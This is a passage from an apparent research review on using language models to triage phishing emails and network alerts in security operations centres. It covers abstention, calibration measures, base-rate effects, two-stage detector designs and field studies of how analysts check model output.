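The review band narrows as the cost of a review rises. If a review costs 3, perhaps because analysts are already busy, the limits move to 3% and 40%. Above a cost of about 4.8, a review is never worthwhile, and the team should flag everything with more than about a 4.8% chance of being an attack. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives more general formulas that allow different review costs for malicious and harmless items.

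This calculation assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right answer and that the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

Small errors matter only near the limits, so that objection is weaker than it sounds. With a limit of 80%, a true probability of 88% leads to the same result as one of 96%. The 1% limit is much harder to apply because the model has to distinguish a 0.5% chance of attack from a 2% chance. Mahendru and Pandit found that models tended to give the phishing emails they missed a score of 0 out of 10, and a rule like this one would close those emails without a review.

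A team can also start from the number of reviews it can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an earlier method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of withheld verdicts below a fixed level. The paper's own method sets separate limits for malicious and harmless items. Separate limits would suit a model like GPT-4.1, which withheld its verdict on a larger share of legitimate sites than of phishing sites in Ji and Kim's test.

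### Whether models abstain when they should

A hedge in a chat reply does not follow Chow's rule, because the model usually has no information about how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. Researchers have instead tested whether models abstain on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even the best models then available did poorly at this on most of its datasets. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (its recall) ranged from nearly perfect on questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

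*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 questions from this benchmark, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The answerable questions ensure that a model cannot score well by abstaining every time. The unanswerable ones fall into six groups:

- the question leaves out necessary information;
- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer is a matter of opinion;
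- the question has several possible meanings;
- the answer has changed since the model's training.

An email without its link destinations, or a flow record without a login history, most closely resembles the *AbstentionBench* questions that lack necessary information. *AbstentionBench* found that post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to respond well to requests, generally made models more accurate and more willing to abstain, but not on these questions. The models often gave a definite answer instead of asking for the missing detail.

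Models that reason at length before answering are not necessarily better at saying when a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but often fail to say in their answers that a problem is unsolvable. If that also holds for security questions, a model may give a confident verdict despite internal signs of uncertainty that it could have reported.

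Work from 2026 suggests that training can change this behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain better on such tasks when they are rewarded for reasoning efficiently. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model trained to write exactly "I don't know" when it abstains, which software can detect by matching the text.

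Without such a signal, another language model has to decide whether a reply is an abstention, and its instructions affect the result. The instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* count a reply as an abstention unless it answers directly, without uncertainty or caveats. Under these instructions, "probably phishing, but I can't see the link" could count as an abstention, whereas the Data61 researchers accepted many tentative replies as verdicts. The judge prompt reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* also includes whether the model being judged should have abstained, which could influence borderline decisions.

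These benchmarks consist of general questions, so they are only indirect evidence about security work. Ji and Kim's tests on phishing websites are closer to that work, and they found models that were uncertain too rarely or too often. Llama was uncertain about only 0.2% of the phishing sites but called 28.7% of them legitimate, so it should have withheld its verdict far more often. Qwen was uncertain about 5,660 phishing sites, but GPT-4.1 correctly identified at least 4,486 of them from the same kinds of evidence, so most of Qwen's uncertain answers came from the model's own limits rather than a lack of evidence.

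### What a forced choice loses

Rehman and colleagues used a fixed output format that did not allow inconclusive answers, and some of their small models gave every flow the same label. If the models had answered in free text, they might have rambled or hedged, which would have given the researchers an earlier sign that something was wrong.

In the Data61 traffic results, 31% of sessions were inconclusive. If the assistant had been required to give a verdict on those sessions, its overall accuracy could have been anywhere from 56% to 87%, or about 72% if it had guessed at random. A person could not have distinguished the guesses from the better-founded verdicts, and so would not have known which ones to check.

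A score preserves some of this information, but a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model has almost no evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides. An analyst can settle the first case by looking up a missing fact, while the second may need a full investigation.

A fixed format can also include a third answer. For the SSH login that could come from a backup script or an attacker, the model might return:

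```
{"prediction": "undecided",
 "reason": "missing evidence",
 "needed": "recent login history for this account"}
```

Software can read an "undecided" answer as easily as a verdict, and it can fetch the login history before involving an analyst. But a weak model may choose "undecided" too often. In Ji and Kim's test, a small open model called Janus was uncertain about 73% of the phishing sites, which would have left people to check most of them.

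## Confidence, base rates and the resulting workload

When only 1% of email is phishing, a model that flags 10% of legitimate messages raises about 11 false alarms for every phishing email it catches. A model's stated confidence could help a team decide which verdicts to act on automatically, but only if it matches how often the model is right on that team's own email or traffic. Language models are too slow to check every network flow, so a fast detector has to screen traffic first. The few systems of this kind that have been measured save time and money, but there is little evidence that the language model makes them more accurate.

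### Acting on a stated confidence

If a model gives each email a probability of being phishing, software can apply the cost-based limits described earlier. It might quarantine emails above 95%, deliver those below 1%, and send the rest to an analyst.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 95% of the emails scored near 95% really are phishing. The scores must also separate phishing from legitimate email. On a set that is half phishing, a program that gives every email a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds apart. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, found a similar problem in Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. After correction, its probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average, but it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal flow 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

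*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews earlier research that found language models tend to overstate their confidence when asked to state it. The probabilities a model internally assigns to its own words can be even less reliable after training on human preferences.

### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true label. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), software groups items with similar stated probabilities into bins, then finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of phishing. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

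| Email | Stated probability of phishing | Truth | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Phishing (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | Phishing (1) | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | Legitimate (0) | 0.81 |
| D | 0.2 | Legitimate (0) | 0.04 |
| E | 0.2 | Legitimate (0) | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.91, so the Brier score is 0.91 / 5 = 0.182. Email C, a confident false alarm, accounts for most of it.

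To calculate the ECE, we put emails A to C in one bin and emails D and E in another. The first bin has an average probability of 0.9, but only two of its three emails are phishing, so the gap is 0.233. The second has an average probability of 0.2 and no phishing emails, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.2) = 0.22.

For both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, zero is the best possible value. ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, and it ignores whether the scores separate the classes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, so it is harder for a useless model to score well on it.

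### Jev and three language models on 1,500 emails

*JEV vs. LLMs* reports both measures for 740 phishing and 760 legitimate emails from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. The models received each email's sender address, subject line, length in words, urgency score and number of spelling errors, and whether it had a link or an attachment, but not the message itself.

Each language model returned a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Jev returned only a label and a confidence.

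| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Average response | Cost per million emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.170 | 0.159 | 0.58 s | $15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.176 | 0.162 | 1.04 s | $93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.201 | 0.183 | 1.25 s | $32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.232 | 0.218 | 1.31 s | $102 |

Jev caught 725 phishing emails and missed 15, a recall of 98.0%, but it also flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails. Its "legitimate" verdicts therefore deserve more trust than its "phishing" verdicts. On this set, it was right about 97% of the emails it called legitimate, but only 71.4% of those it called phishing (its precision).

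None of the four models was calibrated well enough for automatic decisions. Their stated probabilities were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average, so a 95% threshold could allow many more mistakes than intended. Llama's Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 that a program would get by always answering 50%. The many false alarms suggest that the models overestimated the probability of phishing, although the published averages do not show whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low.

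Jev's lead over Nemotron is too small to show which is better. The lead is about 11 emails in a single run, and the difference in ECE is 0.002. The lack of message text probably hurt the performance of all four models, and nobody has documented how the dataset's creator assigned the labels. Jev's speed and price are clearer advantages, though Nemotron's reported price is doubtful because its endpoint is labelled "free".

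Good results on one task may not carry over to another. When Santillana gave Jev 2,021 flows from UNSW-NB15 without examples, it scored a random attack above a random normal flow only 57% of the time, with an ECE of 0.265. The figure for Microsoft's Decision-1 was 54%. Severo and colleagues tested Jev on NSL-KDD and found about 96% on the same measure. The two tests used different datasets and presented the flows differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

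### Correcting the confidence

A team with labelled emails can use them to adjust a model's probabilities. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a stated 90% becomes 75%. The scaling doesn't change how the emails rank by probability.

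One study tested GPT-4 without examples, Llama 3 8B with a few examples, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa on five email collections. After correction, the expected calibration error was 0.030 for GPT-4, 0.034 for Llama and 0.043 for DeBERTa.

These values aren't comparable with Jev's 0.159, although they look far better. Ganiuly and Smaiyl corrected the probabilities before measuring their calibration and gave the models the email text. They also compared confidence in the chosen verdict with accuracy, which can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model is always 90% confident, and is right on 80% of its "phishing" verdicts and all of its "legitimate" ones. With equal numbers of each verdict, its accuracy is 90% and this version of the ECE is zero. The version in *JEV vs. LLMs*, which uses the probability of phishing, would be 0.10.

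Ganiuly and Smaiyl also combined three measures into a trustworthiness index, in which 1 is best:

index = 1 − (0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × variation in F1 between runs + 0.3 × share of verdicts that change after rewording)

The separate measures in the Trustworthiness Calibration Index are more useful than the total. Despite the index's name, differences between these models' scores mostly reflect how consistently they classify reworded emails. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 91% of reworded emails and DeBERTa on 84%, and this gap accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference between their calculated scores. DeBERTa's published index of 0.937 also does not match its components, which give 0.927.

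A calibration correction can stop working when the traffic changes. Santillana trained several conventional detectors and a small neural network on the earlier days of CIC-IDS2017, then tested them on a later day that included a type of attack absent from training. The expected calibration error rose from about 0.04 to 0.40, and recalibrating with labels from the previous day reversed only part of the increase. A team that automates actions based on a detector's confidence therefore needs to keep checking recent cases, including some that no analyst would otherwise open.

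### When the explanation matches the verdict

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) tested fine-tuned language models on phishing for accuracy, self-consistency and the faithfulness of their explanations. *JEV vs. LLMs*, which summarises that work, reports that a plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct classification, so explanations are of limited use for judging confidence.

An explanation can support the verdict and still rest on a misreading. *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (Ali, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model judged a flow to port 21, used for file transfer. The record listed one packet in each direction and a rate of a million packets per second. The model answered "attack" with 80% confidence and cited the high packet rate and short duration as signs of password guessing.

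The rate was calculated from two packets sent within two microseconds, so it did not indicate heavy traffic. The flow may still have belonged to an attack, but this record could not show repeated login attempts. An analyst who checked only whether the reason fitted the verdict would have found nothing wrong.

To test whether an explanation describes what led the model to its answer, an evaluator has to change the evidence. If the model cites a link as its reason but gives the same verdict after the evaluator removes the link, the explanation was probably incomplete.

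### The base-rate problem

Error rates that look tolerable in a balanced test can produce an unmanageable workload when attacks are rare. This table applies error rates from earlier sections for GPT-4o on English emails and Qwen 2.5 7B on UNSW-NB15 flows.

| | Email | Network flows |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious items | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Recall | 88.9% | 85.3% |
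| False-alarm rate | 10% | 28.6% |
| Attacks caught | 89 | 853 |
| False alarms | 990 | About 285,700 |
| Precision | 8% | 0.3% |

In general, if *π* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If an analyst spent five minutes on each flagged item, the emails would take about 90 hours and the flows almost 24,000. These totals are rough, since the recall for email comes from only nine phishing messages and both rates for flows come from a sample of 200. Better estimates would not change the conclusion, because even perfect recall would raise email precision only from 8% to 9%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9% for half the flagged emails to be phishing, and from 28.6% to about 0.09% for half the flagged flows to be malicious.

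Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example was a small site that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters much more than recall because almost all the records are harmless.

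Axelsson expected people to ignore a detector if half its alarms were false. He relied on research into operators of power stations and other industrial plants, and had no experiments on security staff to support this.

Santillana's results show the same effect on test traffic. A combination of signature rules and a small neural network had an estimated precision of 99.7% on a day when 36% of the flows were attacks. The next day, only 0.5% were attacks, and precision fell to 55%. The implied false-alarm rate rose from about 0.2% to 0.4%, but the shortage of attacks caused most of the drop in precision.

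Prevalence also changes the meaning of a confidence score. A model may be perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half phishing, where a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real email is phishing, the starting odds are 99 times lower, and the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. Software can make this correction if the team knows the real prevalence and if phishing and legitimate emails each resemble those in the test set. Temperature scaling cannot, as Santillana proves, because the correction has to shift the odds towards one class, not just make every answer less confident.

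### Reported emails and alerts

Employee reports and alert rules filter out far more harmless items than malicious ones, so attacks make up a larger share of what remains. Filtering multiplies the odds of an attack by the filter's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. In the email example, that is 88.9 / 10, or about nine.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks, while at least 27% came from failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. The share of alerts that are attacks therefore depends heavily on whether failed attempts count.

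This table keeps the earlier recall figures. The 30% share of phishing among reported emails is an assumption.

| What the model judges | Share malicious | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All email | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| Reported email | 30% | 10% | 79% |
| Reported email that is harder to judge | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Network alerts, counting failed attempts as attacks | 27% | 28.6% | 52% |
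| Network alerts, counting only successful attacks | 0.01% | 28.6% | 0.03% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second. People report legitimate emails because something about them looks wrong, and the same detail may mislead a model. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary email is therefore too low for a queue of reported emails. Intrusion alerts have the same problem, because the benign activity that triggers them already matches a suspicious pattern.

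A model also cannot detect attacks that earlier selection has left out of its input. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period that Yang and colleagues studied could not be detected from the network alerts. Similarly, an assistant that reads only reported mail would never see a phishing email that nobody reports.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes most research since Axelsson as responding to his result, usually by sorting alerts after the rules have raised them. A team can also change the rule, for instance by adding an exclusion for a backup server that triggers it every night. That is cheaper than asking a model about the server every night, but attackers who take over the server may then go unnoticed.

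### A fast detector first

The speed differences are large enough to determine the design of a system that handles network traffic. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives times for tree-based classifiers on one processor core. The other rows use results from Santillana and from Severo and colleagues.

| Detector | Time per flow | A million flows, one at a time | Cost of a million flows |
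|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based classifiers | 9 to 37 microseconds | 9 to 37 seconds | Not reported |
| Santillana's small neural network | 0.7 to 1.7 milliseconds | 11 to 28 minutes | Not reported |
| Jev, no examples | 0.2 seconds | 2.4 days | About $45 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, five examples | 2.4 seconds | 28 days | $1,651 |

Running many requests at once shortens the wait but does not lower the cost. Email is less demanding, since checking 10,000 emails with the most expensive model would cost about $1 at the prices in *JEV vs. LLMs*. That estimate is based on short records, and full messages would cost more. The number of false alarms is a stronger reason than cost to run email through another filter first.

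In one design, the language model rechecks only the flows that the fast detector flags. Suppose the fast detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless flows. In the earlier million flows, it would pass on 950 attacks and 9,990 false alarms, a precision of 9%. If the language model kept its earlier error rates on those flows, 810 attacks and about 2,860 false alarms would remain, raising precision to 22%. The second check would remove 71% of the false alarms but miss 140 more attacks. Real results would probably be worse, because the language model is more likely to misclassify harmless flows that the fast detector has already flagged.

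In another design, the fast detector classifies the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. Ali and colleagues built such a system with XGBoost as the first stage. On 5,000 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it passed only 178 (3.6%) to the language model. At that rate, processing a million flows with Gemini would take about a day and cost $59.

The complete system was 98.0% accurate, but how much the language model contributed is unclear. It called 175 of the 178 uncertain flows attacks and marked the other three as unsure. The system's precision and recall imply only 36 false alarms among all 5,000 flows, so at least 139 of those 175 verdicts were correct. A rule that labelled every uncertain flow an attack would have done almost as well. Ali and colleagues do not report the accuracy of XGBoost alone on these flows, which would help to show what the language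 model added.

They also had software learn a confidence threshold for each kind of data, and report that this reduced the cases sent to the language model by 59%. Nearly all of that reduction came from logs of individual computers. For network flows, the number of cases fell only from 195 to 178.

The first stage has to send the right cases to the language model. In Santillana's test, the signature tool Suricata, with more than 52,000 rules, flagged at most 2.2% of the attack flows on any day, even though it had the full packet contents. Many of the attacks were floods and scans, which content rules are not designed to catch. A language model that received only Suricata's alerts would have missed almost all the attack flows.

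For phishing, *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that can either return a quick score or write an answer. The developer's own results use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of phishing emails caught and the share of legitimate emails let through.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick score | 92.5% | 61 ms |
| Written answer | 60.1% | 635 ms |
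| Quick score, with a written answer when unsure | 92.9% | 65 ms |

The combination gained only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all the value came from the quick score. The small increase in time suggests that fewer than 1 in 100 emails needed a written answer. Generating text was slower and much less accurate, so adding a language model's written judgement to a good classifier may not improve it.

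The second stage can also be a conventional classifier. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports that such a classifier reduced the number of harmless flows flagged by a fast detector from 2,517 to 5. However, the published formula takes the higher of the two detectors' scores, so the second detector could never cancel an alarm from the first. The formula therefore does not explain the reduction.

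Studies outside security have tested the confidence gate more thoroughly. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that pairs of language models were more accurate than the best single choice, with average gains of 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points per benchmark. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small model marked student work and passed uncertain cases to a larger one. This cut costs by 49% to 81%, but the Gemini pair lost accuracy because the small model's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly.

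Lower cost does not prove that the confidence score is useful. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used Jev to check whether documents supported a claim and sent uncertain cases to OpenAI's Astra. The pair matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of the cost, but sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well. The pair also let more unsupported claims through than Astra alone did. A security team should compare its confidence score with random selection in the same way, and should count missed attacks separately from overall accuracy.

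The limit needs local testing. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar pair that compares the quality of answers. Choosing the limit with the best average result on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with the stronger model. A more cautious choice, which allowed for the uncertainty in such a small sample, reduced the risk to about 5%. If attacks are rare, 100 randomly chosen flows would probably contain none, so a team would need to add known attacks and then correct the results for their true prevalence.

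## How security analysts use and check the answers

Working analysts mostly ask language models to explain evidence and improve their writing, and seldom ask whether something is an attack. When an assistant drafts a whole report, analysts keep its evidence more often than its verdict or advice. Microsoft reports large gains from an agent that sorts emails reported as phishing, but none of the field studies below measured how many attacks such a system would miss if it closed those reports on its own.

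### What analysts ask for

The CSIRO field trial is the largest record of analysts using a language model at work. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and had volunteered to try the tool.

| What the analyst wanted | Share of queries | Typical wording |
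|---|---|---|
| To understand, analyse or write a command | 31% | "what does [x] do" |
| To write or edit text | 22% | "make this better" |
| To understand or write code and search patterns | 11% | "what does this script do" |
| A verdict | About 4% | "is it malicious" |

The last row overlaps with the others, because an analyst could ask for a verdict on a command. By contrast, participants in the Data61 experiment asked for a classification in about half their questions about email, but they were non-experts who had to classify every email.

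Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves. Analysts may also have asked for few verdicts because they knew GPT-4 often lacked the information to reach one. It had no connection to the internet or to the company's systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It could therefore explain what a command does, but often could not judge whether that command was normal on a particular customer's computer.

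Analysts could also get much of a verdict without asking for one, because the model's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour, such as a command that tried to log in without a password.

Analysts varied widely in how much they used the model. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used it only lightly. Thirteen light users stopped within two months, nine of them without any sign of frustration. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped immediately after the model refused a request. Two other analysts saw apparent errors and kept using the model for months. A single bad answer can therefore discourage an analyst, but these cases are too few to show whether errors or refusals discourage use more.

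The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct or saved time. They also removed 32 queries that received no meaningful response, so their data provide little information about inconclusive answers. CSIRO plans a follow-up that will combine two years of queries with analysts' accounts of the tool.

### Which uses practitioners accept

Security practitioners interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 showed a similar preference for help with reading and writing. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each participant listed possible uses of language models and rated the impact and feasibility of each use.

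Incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence scored well on both. Participants also valued help with unfamiliar logs. One participant could not read the log from an unfamiliar wireless controller unaided, so they gave a model the log and the controller's manual.

Most participants did not consider language models ready for detection or incident analysis, for several reasons:

- An alarm should not depend on chance, and a language model may answer the same question differently on another occasion.
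- A SOC can generate millions of log entries a day, too many to put through a language model.
- A general model does not know the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

About half the participants blamed the last problem on their own SOC, which had not given the model the right data. This data is hard to collect in many organisations because their security products do not work well together.

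Some of these objections were predictions, since participants had only imagined using a language model to find anomalies in logs. They were somewhat less doubtful about phishing. One SOC had built a tool to examine more than 300 emails that had evaded its spam filter, and the results pleasantly surprised its analyst. Participants had also seen models flag emails because of broken English or foreign-sounding phrases, which fits the extra false alarms on translated emails described earlier.

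The analysts worried about both missed attacks and false alarms. If a model classifies an attack as harmless, the attackers stay in the network. If it classifies harmless activity as an attack and software acts on that answer, the organisation may block a business partner or disconnect an important server. Some false alarms do little harm, however. One analyst considered a wrongly locked account a minor problem because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

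Participants feared missed threats more than false alarms, and a majority wanted language models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That works only while people have time to check. Participants said time pressure and fatigue lead analysts to accept a model's answer without verifying it, and extra false alarms would add to both.

Participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks the researchers presented. One manager said an analyst might skip a review because the model has been reliable, then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Another participant pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so asking for an explanation may increase misplaced trust.

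These opinions come from people interested enough in the subject to volunteer, and the researchers' list of risks may have drawn their attention to over-reliance. But *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 892 Reddit posts about security work, which nobody had asked the writers to post. Most of the uses described were decision support. Practitioners rarely let a model handle an incident from start to finish, and they complained about the effort of verifying its output. Nath, Huang and colleagues could not confirm that the writers held the jobs they claimed.

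### Summaries of incidents

Writing is the most widely accepted use of language models, but analysts still need to check the results. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries became more readable and consistent and took less effort.

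Google (2024) reports that generative AI helped its incident teams write summaries 51% faster and improved the summaries' quality. Google was reporting on its own staff, whereas Kramer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. The two results are compatible if people correct the drafts.

Omissions in a model's incident summary are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can check a suspicious claim against the logs, but has to know the incident well to notice that the summary leaves out a second compromised account. The analyst who investigated the incident can notice this, but a manager or customer who reads only the summary can't.

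### An assistant built inside a SOC

The most detailed evidence on how analysts check a model's work comes from the university SOC described at the start. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (September 2026), two researchers who had joined the SOC as analysts describe the Companion, an assistant they built there with colleagues.

An analyst gives the Companion a ticket number. It retrieves the alert, looks up outside addresses in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal computer involved, and identifies the device and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read data but cannot change anything, so a failed investigation only wastes time. For most of the trial, it used a 30-billion-parameter model on the SOC's own hardware.

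Analysts hardly used the Companion at first, trying it on three tickets in more than four weeks. Its draft reports correctly described what the reputation services had returned, but analysts had no quick way to confirm this, and one repeated every lookup by hand.

The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of each service's page to its draft, as analysts already did in their own reports. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots on 90% of later tickets, and by the last four weeks they were using the Companion for almost half of all tickets. Other things also changed, including the layout of the reports, and three early tickets are a weak baseline. Still, the researchers saw the largest shift in attitude when the screenshots were added.

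The model produces only text, so it cannot invent a screenshot, and an analyst can trust that the service really gave the result shown. But the screenshot does not prove that the result supports the verdict.

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed for 108 tickets. The analysts used all or part of the draft's text on 98 tickets, agreed with its verdict on 72, and kept its recommendation on 74.

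| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

On the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They did this for 24 of the 40 uncertain drafts and 10 of the 30 malicious ones, and usually kept the rest of the text. On 26 tickets, they also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty.

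The analysts could often settle a case using their knowledge of the university. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they closed as benign, 15 concerned connections to a tunnelling service, which lets people reach a computer from outside the network. The alert looks suspicious by itself, but students often set up such tunnels on their own devices. The Companion might have reached the same conclusion if it had a record of how the SOC had closed earlier alerts of this type.

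In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion called the case malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers consider only one a clear error by the Companion. In that case, the alert included a link to a known malicious program as background, and the Companion reported the program as if it were on the computer. Either label was reasonable in the other six, for instance when a firewall had already blocked the traffic.

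The Companion also made up a web address on one ticket. The address matched the pattern in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on 17 of the 108 tickets. On the rest, they used the draft, edited it or wrote their own report.

No independent analyst rechecked the tickets, which matters most for the 38 drafts with a benign verdict. Analysts agreed with all 38 after reading the Companion's reasoning. They may have been right each time, or they may have accepted a wrong verdict that looked reasonable. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, to reduce the risk of missed errors, so the results may not apply to beginners.

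The time saved is also uncertain. The researchers estimate it at 30% to 50% for the three main users, but they based the comparison on those analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand.

| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

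The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger than the table shows. But analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they may have chosen easy ones.

Hahn and colleagues had a similar experience during six months in a multinational company's SOC. Analysts there were sceptical of tools based on language models, but adopted them after helping the researchers revise them. In both projects, researchers were on hand to fix whatever the analysts disliked. Most buyers of a finished product would not have that help.

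### What a confident error costs

A confident wrong answer is dangerous because it causes the analyst no immediate problem. If it leads the analyst to dismiss an attack, analysts may never look at the alert again.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews several experiments on how people respond to older alarm systems. When people were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, they responded to about that share of its alarms. When they had too little information to verify the alarms, they tended to accept all of them or ignore all of them. This fits what happened with the Companion, where analysts at first ignored correct results that they could not verify.

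The Data61 experiment linked definite wording to agreement but could not show that the wording caused it. Thurner and colleagues propose a test that would help, in which senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure while the researchers varied whether the model gave its reasons, its sources or its confidence.

### What a false alarm costs

Layman and Roden measured how much time false alarms take. They asked 51 people, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to judge 50 alerts, each about one account logging in from two distant cities. For one group, 25 of the alerts were false, and for the other, 43 were, which is closer to the rate in a real security operations center.

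| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Average share of real attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Average share of false alarms escalated | 28% | 23% |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. People with more false alarms took 40% longer, and most of what they escalated was harmless.

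This group escalated a slightly smaller share of the false alarms than the other group did, but had 43 to judge instead of 25, so the drop in precision does not mean that its members judged each alert less carefully. This is the base-rate problem again, with people in place of a detector. The longer time is a more direct drawback, although false alarms may take longer to judge than real ones.

The experiment also gives little sign that false alarms wear people down. The two groups escalated different shares of the real attacks, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098), and both groups rated the task as equally demanding and frustrating. However, the task took less than an hour, and fatigue in a security operations center builds up over months.

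Layman and Roden describe other experiments that suggest people do worse when attacks are very rare. Sawyer and Hancock found that people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, and the effect was clear when only 1% of emails were malicious. Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alerts of which 52% were real attacks and another on alerts of which 12% were. On a later set of alerts, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. An analyst who sees almost nothing but false alarms may therefore get too little practice at recognising attacks.

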